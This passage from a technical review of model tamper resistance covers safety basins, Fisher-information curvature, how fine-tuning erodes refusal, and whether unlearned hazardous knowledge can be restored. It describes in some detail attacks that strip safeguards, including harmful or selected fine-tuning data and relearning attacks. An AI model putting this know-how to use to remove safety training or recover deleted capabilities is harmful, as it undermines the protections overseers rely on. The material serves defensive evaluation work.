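Ponkshe and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether models with more safety-specific alignment directions are more fragile. Specificity can be measured in each of the five models by how much larger a share of the rise in harmfulness the top half of the directions produced than a random half did. This measure has a rank correlation of 0.10 with the full rise in harmfulness. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results don't suggest a strong one.

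As with separability in activations, the effect of entanglement in the weights may depend on the attack. Entanglement seems to make a safeguard harder to delete without damaging the model's other abilities. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the safety-related parts, models with a special form of safety training lost much more accuracy on harmless tasks than their ordinary counterparts. But shared weights could make a safeguard more fragile under fine-tuning, because training for an unrelated purpose is more likely to disturb it.

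Both approaches also leave out how strongly refusal responds to a given change in the weights. The alignment update shows where earlier training moved the model, but a small new change may not be dangerous even in a direction where the earlier change was large. Curvature-based definitions, such as the one Springer and colleagues use, pick out the directions in which small changes affect safety most.

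## Measuring how sharply safety falls as the weights move

Two models can refuse harmful requests equally well on release and still differ in how much their weights can change before refusal fails. Researchers often picture this as a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A well-trained chat model sits on low ground, and its tamper resistance should depend on how far the low ground extends and how steeply it rises beyond. Researchers measure this by adding random noise to the weights and testing the model, or by calculating the landscape's curvature at the model's weights. An auditor can do either before release without fine-tuning the model.

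### The safety basin and its score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions. They rescaled each random direction $d$ layer by layer to match the size of the layer's own weights $\theta_\ell$:

$$\hat{d}_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert}\, \lVert \theta_\ell \rVert$$

A step of $\alpha$ = 0.1 along $\hat{d}$ therefore changes every layer by a tenth of its size. At each step they measured $S(\alpha)$, the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model answered. In all four models, the percentage stayed close to its original value for small steps and then rose abruptly. They called the flat region a safety basin.

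Their VISAGE score summarises the basin in one number:

$$\mathrm{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[\,100 - S(\alpha)\,\right], \quad S(\alpha) < 100$$

The team averaged the score over three random directions, after a trial with eight showed that three gave nearly the same result. With 20 steps per direction and 80 requests per step, the model has to produce about 4,800 answers.

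The condition on the right of the formula can greatly change a model's score. Suppose one model refuses every request up to a step of 0.4 and none beyond it, and another does the same at 0.1. Both score 100 if the average leaves out the points where the model answers every request, but they score 80 and 20 if it includes them. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work, but width is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

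The published ranking puts Llama 3 first, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. It uses each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Llama 3 had none, so the team gave it Llama 2's. They also computed scores with other system prompts:

| Model | Default | None | Role-play | Llama 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 81.1 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
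| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Vicuna beats Mistral in every column except the default, and Llama 3 drops to third place with the role-play prompt. Anyone who downloads a model can choose its system prompt, so it isn't clear why an auditor should prefer the default ranking.

### Comparing the score with fine-tuning results

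Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only two of the four models on harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each answered.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests before fine-tuning, so an ordinary refusal test would have led to the same prediction. The difference after fine-tuning was never more than four points, and both models had lost almost all their refusals after ten examples. The score also isn't very stable, since the paper reports 73.3 for Vicuna here and 77.4 with its default prompt elsewhere.

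Later researchers have kept using VISAGE without filling this gap. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.1 after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 28.8 after fine-tuning with a defence called Vaccine. These scores describe damage that fine-tuning had already done. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 random directions, which should make the average more precise, but it sets the range of steps separately for each model, so the scores are hard to compare between models.

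### Random directions and the attacker's direction

An attacker who fine-tunes a model moves its weights along a specific path, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction is nearly at right angles to that path. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, the typical cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or roughly 0.00001 for a model with seven billion weights. So even if safety barely changes along 100 random directions, that is weak evidence about the direction fine-tuning follows.

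The effect of moving the weights can depend enormously on the direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of direction at matching step lengths. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave safety unchanged at a small noise level. They then searched for the most damaging direction, and the smallest step they plotted along it destroyed all the abilities they tested.

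Directions produced by fine-tuning fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's own later version was about as harmless as a random one, but the direction produced by training on Alpaca had a narrower basin. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful data, while general knowledge, maths and coding survived. An attacker would want this combination, which a random direction is very unlikely to produce.

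Chen and colleagues also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including a deliberate attack. But the guarantee applies only to a smoothed model that they construct for the purpose. In ordinary released models, they found that safety drops abruptly when the weights move in the worst direction.

The width of the safety basin may not be specific to safety. Chen and colleagues found that, in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, it was about as wide as the basin for general ability. If a random step breaks the whole model at the same point as its refusals, the width measures general fragility. But Peng and colleagues found that models still wrote fluently outside the safety basin, and that accuracy on knowledge questions fell gradually from the centre. An evaluator would therefore need to test ability at each step to know whether the score reflects a loss of safety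 alone or a general breakdown.

Other work also suggests that the basin is less uniform than the first plots implied. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe much farther along the line between its unaligned and aligned weights than along a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning. They describe the basin as a narrow corridor. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Peng and colleagues ranked highest, and reports that adding noise to its weights or storing them at lower precision consistently made harmful requests succeed more often.

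### Fisher information

Curvature measurements look for the sharp directions instead of hoping to hit them by chance. The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to small changes in its weights:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \right]$$

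Computing the matrix $F$ starts with a request $x$ from a set $D$ of safety prompts and an answer $y$ that the model produces. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the rate at which the log-probability of that answer changes with each weight. $F$ is the average, over many requests and answers, of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top F v$ is the average squared rate of change along $v$, so a high value means the direction is sharp.

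The matrix also gives an estimate of how much a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ alters the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular to each other, and each eigenvalue is the sensitivity along its eigenvector.

Suppose model A has one direction with an eigenvalue of 1,000, model B has 1,000 directions with an eigenvalue of 1 each, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. A random step does the same damage to both on average, because the average depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues. But a step of length 1 along the sharpest direction does 500 units of damage in model A and 0.5 in model B. Within the range where this approximation holds, measuring the average damage from random noise can't reveal that model A has a far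 more dangerous direction.

Researchers rarely compute the Fisher matrix exactly. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) explains that drawing answers from the model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use the "empirical" Fisher, which uses answers from a fixed dataset. For safety, these are usually refusals or other safe replies. The choice of answers can change the result considerably.

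### How training can bend towards the sharp directions

Springer and colleagues set out in detail how harmless fine-tuning could come to disturb the few directions in which safety is most sensitive. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions hold nearly all of the Fisher information for a safety behaviour, and each has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$.
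- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning update is almost at right angles to those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later updates towards them. The strength of this turn is $\gamma$.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this works. Both start at 0. Safety depends only on $y$, and moving $y$ costs $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$ in safety. The fine-tuning task has the loss

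$$L(x, y) = -x - c\,x\,y$$

Training lowers this loss. At the start, its slope with respect to $y$ is $-cx = 0$, so the first update changes only $x$ and looks perfectly safe. Once $x$ is positive, however, the task also benefits from a larger $y$, and each further update pushes $y$ up. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $ct^2/2$. The safety loss is therefore

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \left( \frac{c\,t^2}{2} \right)^2 = \frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

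This is the fourth-power law. With $\lambda$ = 100 and $c$ = 0.1, it gives:

| Change | Training time | Coupling c | Distance moved in y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Twice the time | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Twice the coupling | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

If training time is measured as the number of updates multiplied by their size, doubling it multiplies the loss by 16. Doubling the coupling multiplies the loss by 4. Because the loss grows with training time in this way, it is barely visible at first and then rises quickly, which is how Springer and colleagues explain apparently sudden collapses of refusal.

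In this example, a defence that removed the $y$ component from only the first update would achieve nothing, because that update has no $y$ component. Removing it from every update would work here, but in a real model the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so the defender would have to keep finding them again.

The fourth-power law describes only fine-tuning that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions. If the first update points partly along them, the distance moved along them grows in proportion to $t$ and the safety loss in proportion to $t^2$. Springer and colleagues expect this faster initial growth when a task directly changes safety behaviour. Such tasks presumably include deliberate harmful fine-tuning, so the fourth-power law mainly describes accidental damage.

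### Weak points in the derivation

The theory assumes that the released model behaves ideally on safety, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. It also assumes continuous gradient descent, whereas real fine-tuning takes finite steps on random batches of data. When the sensitive directions rotate during training, the law holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

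The proof also has a gap. It shows that the safety loss is at least a term proportional to $t^4$ minus an error of up to some multiple of $t^3$. For short training times, the error can be larger than the $t^4$ term, since $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$ at $t$ = 0.1. The lower bound may then be negative, which guarantees nothing. For longer times, the approximations behind the proof may fail. The derivation therefore makes the law plausible but doesn't establish it.

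A smaller inconsistency is that the loss grows with $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$ in the main text but with $\gamma^2t^4$ in the appendix proof. The appendix version matches the definition of $\gamma$, which already includes the sensitivity. In the example with two weights, $\gamma^2$ equals $\lambda c^2$, so multiplying by $\lambda$ again would count the sensitivity twice.

The law can also only describe the beginning of training, because a refusal rate can't fall below zero. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model whose refusals came from preference training, unsafe answers rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 harmless examples and only to 67.9% after 5,000.

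### What the experiments support

Springer and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first estimated the Fisher matrix for each block of weights and found that its eigenvalues dropped off steeply, as the theory requires. Part of this drop was inevitable because they built each matrix from the gradients of only 100 safe answers. Such a matrix can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, even though they projected the gradients into 4,096 dimensions.

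They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each result. The score inserts the actual weight change into the Fisher formula, so it is high when the change lies in directions where safety is sensitive. A judge model rated the tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the ratings after fine-tuning all the weights:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
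|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful examples than for the harmless datasets. It did not flag the selected Alpaca examples, although they did about as much damage as the bad advice. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, which is a serious limitation.

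Like the energy-kept ratio, the score can be computed only after someone has fine-tuned the model. Springer and colleagues still present it as a way to assess risk in advance, because it doesn't require testing the tuned model's behaviour. Their results support the idea that changes in sensitive directions do damage. The experiments didn't test the most distinctive parts of the theory, which are that curvature steers training into those directions and that the damage follows a fourth power. The team considered the coupling to require too much computation, and they didn't measure how the safety loss grew over time.

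The closest evidence on timing comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They tracked Qwen3-8B during harmless fine-tuning and measured how far its weights moved in a "danger direction", which they obtained by training a copy on harmful data. At first the weights moved quickly in that direction, but a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. This late drop fits a basin with a steep edge. The slowing movement doesn't resemble the accelerating drift in the theory, although the danger direction may differ from the directions the Fisher matrix identifies.

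### Sharpness and the loss of refusal

Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix to study a Llama model before and after harmless fine-tuning. They defined sharpness as the matrix's largest eigenvalue for each block of weights and calculated it from harmful requests paired with refusals.

Safety was more concentrated than ordinary ability. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness of refusal by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in an output matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the final step, from recognising harm to refusing, fragile again.

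A hundredfold fall in sharpness from extra safety training came with a modest improvement in resistance at best, which suggests that low sharpness does not reliably predict resistance. The original Llama chat model went from 6.2% unsafe answers to 75.4% after the 100 examples. A version with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples went from 0% to 59.6%, while the version described earlier, with only 256 such examples, reached 85.7%.

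The way they estimated sharpness may explain this. Suppose a model refuses with probability $p$, which depends on a single internal preference score. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that score is $1 - p$, and the empirical Fisher squares it. If safety training raises $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99, the squared gradient falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100. The true Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, falls only from 0.09 to about 0.01. Much of the measured flattening could therefore come from the model becoming more confident in its refusals, without becoming harder to change. The rise after fine-tuning could likewise be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. This doesn't explain why the rise was limited to the last layers, so Guo and colleagues may still be right about where the damage occurs.

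Their study can't show whether the Fisher measure tracks loss of refusal across models. They measured refusal in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but their layer-by-layer Fisher results cover only Llama. They also didn't compare sharpness before fine-tuning with later loss of refusal in a larger set of models, the comparison a forecaster needs.

Such a comparison would also be difficult because Fisher values, like counts of an attacker's updates, depend on how a model's weights are parameterized. Replacing $\theta$ with $2\varphi$ in the earlier one-weight example would quadruple the Fisher information. An auditor would have to correct for such differences before concluding that one model is sharper than another. Peng and colleagues' layer-by-layer rescaling corrects for some of them.

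Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that steers fine-tuning towards flatter regions. With 100 harmless examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 72.4% to 18.7% in a Qwen model with extra safety training, but only from 85.7% to 77.6% in its Llama counterpart. With 5,000 examples, the Qwen model's rate rose to 52.1%. Flatness may therefore offer some protection against small amounts of accidental damage, but an attacker can leave out ASAM, as they can Safe LoRA.

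### The unknown fine-tuning task

Even a perfect measure of curvature would not be enough for an auditor to predict safety loss from the fourth-power law. The model alone determines the sensitive directions, but the coupling also depends on the data that someone later uses for fine-tuning. In the example with two weights, a sensitivity of 100 and a coupling of 0.1 give the same safety loss as a sensitivity of 25 and a coupling of 0.2. A model that looks four times safer before release would therefore lose its safeguards just as quickly when fine-tuned on a task with twice the coupling.

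Springer and colleagues' results show how much the task matters. Among the three harmless datasets, the maths problems did the most damage to Qwen3-1.7B and the least to Llama-3.2-3B. The team trained the two models with different step sizes, which may explain why the damage to Qwen was greater overall. But each model's step size was the same for every dataset, so it doesn't easily explain why the order reversed. A developer who ranked these two models by resistance to maths training would learn little about which one is safer to fine-tune on conversation summaries.

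Researchers have had more success when they can inspect the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues gave each training example a risk score based on whether one update on it would move the weights more towards a harmful model or a safer one. They ranked the examples in two harmless datasets by risk, took five groups of 1,000 examples, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. In 10 of 12 settings, the share of harmful requests the models answered fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. In one of these settings, Qwen3-8B answered 71.3% after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the safest. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for Qwen3-32B, which answered between 28.9% and 2.0% of harmful requests, depending on the group.

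The differences are large, even though all the datasets look harmless. They also suggest that some of the risk comes from the data and carries over from one model to another, in contrast to the reversal Springer and colleagues found.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built several versions of Llama 2 whose safety training data resembled the later fine-tuning data to different degrees. After the 13-billion-parameter model learned to summarise conversations, the high-similarity version gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests and the low-similarity version to 70%. The high-similarity versions had started out about six percentage points less safe on average, so similarity may account for only part of the difference. Similarity was a poor guide to safety after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data. With 5,000 safety examples and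 no further defence, the high-similarity 7-billion-parameter model ended up slightly safer, giving harmful answers to 67% of requests compared with 70% for the low-similarity model.

Both methods suit companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers. Such a company sees the data before training starts and can remove risky examples, reject the job, or monitor the tuned model. Hsiung and colleagues propose that the company keep several safety-trained models and pick the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data.

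The developer of an open-weight model can't see what data others use to fine-tune it or refuse to let them. It could calculate risk scores for popular public datasets and estimate how often ordinary users will weaken the safeguards by accident. But an attacker can choose the most damaging data available, so an average over typical tasks would underestimate the danger from deliberate attacks.

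## Forecasting whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

Unlearning removes specified knowledge from a trained model, and it may be easier to forecast whether this removal will last than whether refusals will. The developer has the weights from before and after unlearning, so an auditor can subtract one set from the other to see exactly what changed. The auditor can do the same for the post-training that teaches refusal, but the difference will include many changes unrelated to refusal. With unlearning, the auditor also knows what knowledge an attacker would want to recover. Unlearning methods differ enough in how much knowledge comes back to make a forecast worthwhile.

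### What unlearning aims at and how researchers score it

The material to remove is the forget set, and everything the model should keep is the retain set. Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so developers change the finished model. One simple method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector and is meant to leave its other activations unchanged.

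Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separate two aims that are usually both called unlearning. "Untraining" cancels the influence of particular training examples, while unlearning in their sense removes a concept or capability that the model may have picked up from many sources. Of the two best-known benchmarks, TOFU is closer to untraining and WMDP is closer to unlearning. In TOFU, researchers teach a model invented biographies, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. A second model trained only on the remaining biographies shows what perfect forgetting would look like. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It has no such reference model, because nobody can list every training document that contributed to that knowledge.

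Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much knowledge a model has. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the options never appear side by side.

On TOFU, a common measure is extraction strength:

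$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $k$ is the number of opening tokens the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. For a 20-token answer, extraction strength is 0.10 if the model needs 18 tokens and 0.75 if it needs five.

### How forgotten material comes back

A relearning attack briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and repeats the test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions on TOFU, fine-tuning on the retained biographies, the forgotten ones, or both. (A different Chen team compared safety basins.) The table gives extraction strength for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over the three sizes of forget set. Utility is a combined score on material the model should keep.

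| Method | Utility before attack | Before attack | After training on retained data | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the forget set | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient difference | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Selective pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
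| Forget–retain pruning | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |

Before the attack, RMU looked like one of the best of the five methods, with the highest utility and the second-lowest extraction strength. The strongest attack raised its extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.742. On average, the model could then reproduce the rest of an answer when given about a quarter of it, compared with about 90% before the attack.

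The same attack raised the model that had never seen the forgotten biographies only from 0.064 to 0.071. It taught that model little new material, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in place. Longer attacks are harder to interpret because some of the recovery is ordinary learning. In a separate test with the largest forget set, after ten passes over the data, a model unlearned with RMU reached 0.999, and the one that had never learned the material reached 0.365.

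Training on harmless data can be enough to recover unlearned knowledge. In the table, RMU reached 0.412 after training on retained biographies alone. On another model, Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing, and fine-tuning on retained data then restored it to 42.4%.

The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to make image classifiers forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The classifiers were small enough to retrain from scratch without these pictures, and a classifier retrained this way still recognised about half of them. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level, but fine-tuning on the other training pictures then raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the retrained classifier at about half,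 so the recovery came from information the unlearned classifiers still stored rather than from learning to recognise unusual aeroplanes in general.

### The distance hypothesis

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had not moved the weights far enough. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_u$ the unlearned ones, the distance is

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2$$

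Methods with larger distances generally resisted relearning better. The team then designed two methods to increase the distance. One added random noise to all the weights before further training on the retain set, and the other directly rewarded the classifier for moving away from its original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, though the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

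The team changed the distance and saw resistance rise, which is better evidence than a comparison of existing methods. But there is another possible explanation. Both new methods trained for up to 100 passes on the retained pictures while disturbing the weights, which resembles retraining from scratch. The classifiers may have resisted because they had partly relearned the task without the forgotten pictures, and the change in distance may have been a by-product.

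In language models, how far unlearning moves the weights predicts recovery less well. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that RMU moved the 1B model's weights slightly farther than gradient difference or negative preference optimisation did, yet it allowed the most recovery. Selective pruning moved the weights farther than forget–retain pruning (121 versus 81) but allowed more recovery.

Random noise gives the clearest example of distance failing to predict resistance. The researchers added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B until the distance was 404, close to the 443 produced by their own pruning method. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% originally, and fine-tuning on retained data did not raise the figure. A forecast based on distance would have rated this model resistant, although it had forgotten almost nothing and so had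 almost nothing to recover.

### The Forget–Retain Alignment Gap

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that which weights an edit changes matters more than how far it moves them. Their score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is higher when an edit changes weights that matter more for the forget set, and lower when it changes weights that matter more for the retain set.

The auditor runs samples of both sets through the original model and records how active each input channel of each weight matrix is. Call these activity levels $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ for channel $j$. The weight $W_{ij}$, which connects channel $j$ to output $i$, then has two importance scores:

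$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Let $D$ hold the squared change in each weight. The score compares the pattern of changes with the two patterns of importance, across all the matrices at once:

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

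A matrix with four weights shows how this works. Its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first input channel is twice as active on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second is the reverse. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $\mathcal{F}$ has rows (4, 0.5) and (2, 1), and $\mathcal{R}$ has rows (1, 2) and (0.5, 4). Each has length √21.25, or 4.61. Now compare three edits:

| Edit | Distance | Match with forget importance | Match with retain importance | FRAG |
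|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the top-left weight to zero | 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Set the bottom-right weight to zero | 2 | 0.22 | 0.87 | −0.65 |
| Change every weight by 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

For the first edit, $D$ has a single nonzero entry of 4 in the top left. Its cosine with $\mathcal{F}$ is (4 × 4) / (4.61 × 4) = 0.87. All three edits move the weights equally far, but only the first targets the forget set. The score needs its second term because a change to every weight, as in the third row, matches the forget importance almost as well as the targeted edit does. In the Qwen experiment, noise matched the forget importance better than pruning did (0.38 versus 0.22). Subtracting the match with retain importance reduced the noise's score to 0.004, compared with 0.092 for pruning.

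The argument for why such a score should predict recovery comes from the gradient. For a matrix that multiplies its input $x$, the slope of the training loss with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i \, x_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the slope with respect to output $i$. If channel $j$ is silent on the attacker's data, $x_j$ is zero and training on that data can't move the weight. An edit placed there should survive fine-tuning on retained text.

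In real models, channels are rarely completely inactive, and the team notes that nearly every weight matters somewhat for both sets. Common training methods also rescale each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient may still move about as fast as the others. The team acknowledges that the argument weakens once the attacker has the forgotten text, because that text reactivates the channels.

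The score also doesn't depend on the size of the edit. Reducing the top-left weight by 0.002 instead of 2 would still give 0.65, although the model would behave almost exactly as it did before the edit. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the model has forgotten something before relying on the score.

### How well the score ranks unlearned models

The main test covers 30 unlearned models, made by applying five methods with three sizes of forget set to Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues left out models whose general ability had collapsed. They measured the rank correlation between each predictor and the rise in extraction strength under the strongest attack. A good predictor should have a strongly negative correlation. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. One of the five methods, forget–retain pruning, is the team's own and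 uses the same importance scores as FRAG, so they repeated the test without it. On the remaining 24 models, the correlation was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

The model-by-model results in the same paper reproduce only one of the second pair of figures. For those 24 models, the listed distances and recoveries give exactly −0.10, but the listed FRAG values give a correlation no stronger than −0.38, rather than −0.74. Even −0.38 assumes the most favourable order among FRAG values that are tied after rounding to three decimals. The −0.74 may come from another version of the score. A comparison of alternatives elsewhere in the paper describes FRAG's importance term as weight size times activity on the forget set, without the division by activity on the retain set. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, −0.74 is weak support for the formula as published.

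Most of the remaining correlation comes from the difference between pruned and densely edited models. Six of the 24 models had undergone selective pruning, which sets a small share of the weights to zero. The other 18 came from dense methods, which change nearly all the weights slightly. The pruned models recovered less, and their FRAG values were at least ten times higher than those of the dense models. A yes-or-no label for pruning would correlate with recovery at −0.44, slightly better than FRAG does on the listed values. Among the 18 dense models, FRAG's correlation with recovery is about 0.1, too weak to rank them. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates dense from selective edits much better than it ranks dense methods. This is a serious limitation for auditors, since most popular unlearning methods are dense.

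Even a confirmed correlation would not verify the argument from gradients, because the test used the attack for which that argument is weakest, in which the attacker has both sets of biographies.

The principle may be more useful for designing edits than for forecasting. Forget–retain pruning ranks the weights in each row of a matrix by

$$S_{ij} = \mathrm{rank}(\mathcal{F}_{ij}) - \beta\, \mathrm{rank}(\mathcal{R}_{ij}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

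and sets the top few percent to zero. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the method protects retained knowledge, and $\lambda$ favours large weights, whose removal has a noticeable effect. When the team compared versions of RMU and forget–retain pruning with similar utility, the pruned models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less. But the protection is expensive. On Qwen2.5-14B, pruning lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9% and MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%. It also delays recovery more than it prevents it. In the ten-pass attack that took RMU to 0.999, the pruned model reached 0.752, about twice the score of the model that had never learned the material.

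Computing FRAG takes 25 seconds for the 1B model and about four minutes for the 14B model. The team's shortest attack took about half an hour on the 1B model and over an hour on the 14B model. This modest time saving matters mainly to an auditor who would otherwise run many attacks.

The auditor also needs the original weights and a sample of the hazardous text. A developer can share these with a trusted evaluator but can't publish them, because anyone with the original weights would have no need to attack the unlearned model. People who download the unlearned model therefore can't check its score.

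### Changes in sensitivity

A second comparison of before and after uses the Fisher information from the previous section. Ataee and Triantafillou estimate it for each weight separately. If $\hat{F}$ is the resulting list of sensitivities on a given text, the shift caused by unlearning is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \hat{F}(\theta_0) - \hat{F}(\theta_u) \rVert}{\lVert \hat{F}(\theta_0) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

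They computed the shift separately for hazardous text, for related text the model should keep, and for general text. They then ran the same relearning attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B unlearned with 11 methods. The last column gives the accuracy recovered on WMDP, in percentage points.

| Group | Methods | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
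| Almost unchanged | 3 | under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | 5 | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | 3 | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

Larger shifts on hazardous text were associated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). This is the opposite of what the distance hypothesis would suggest, but differences between the groups explain most of the correlation. The first three methods had barely altered the model, so it had lost nothing that an attack could restore. The collapsed models had lost their general ability to answer questions, so they also recovered almost nothing.

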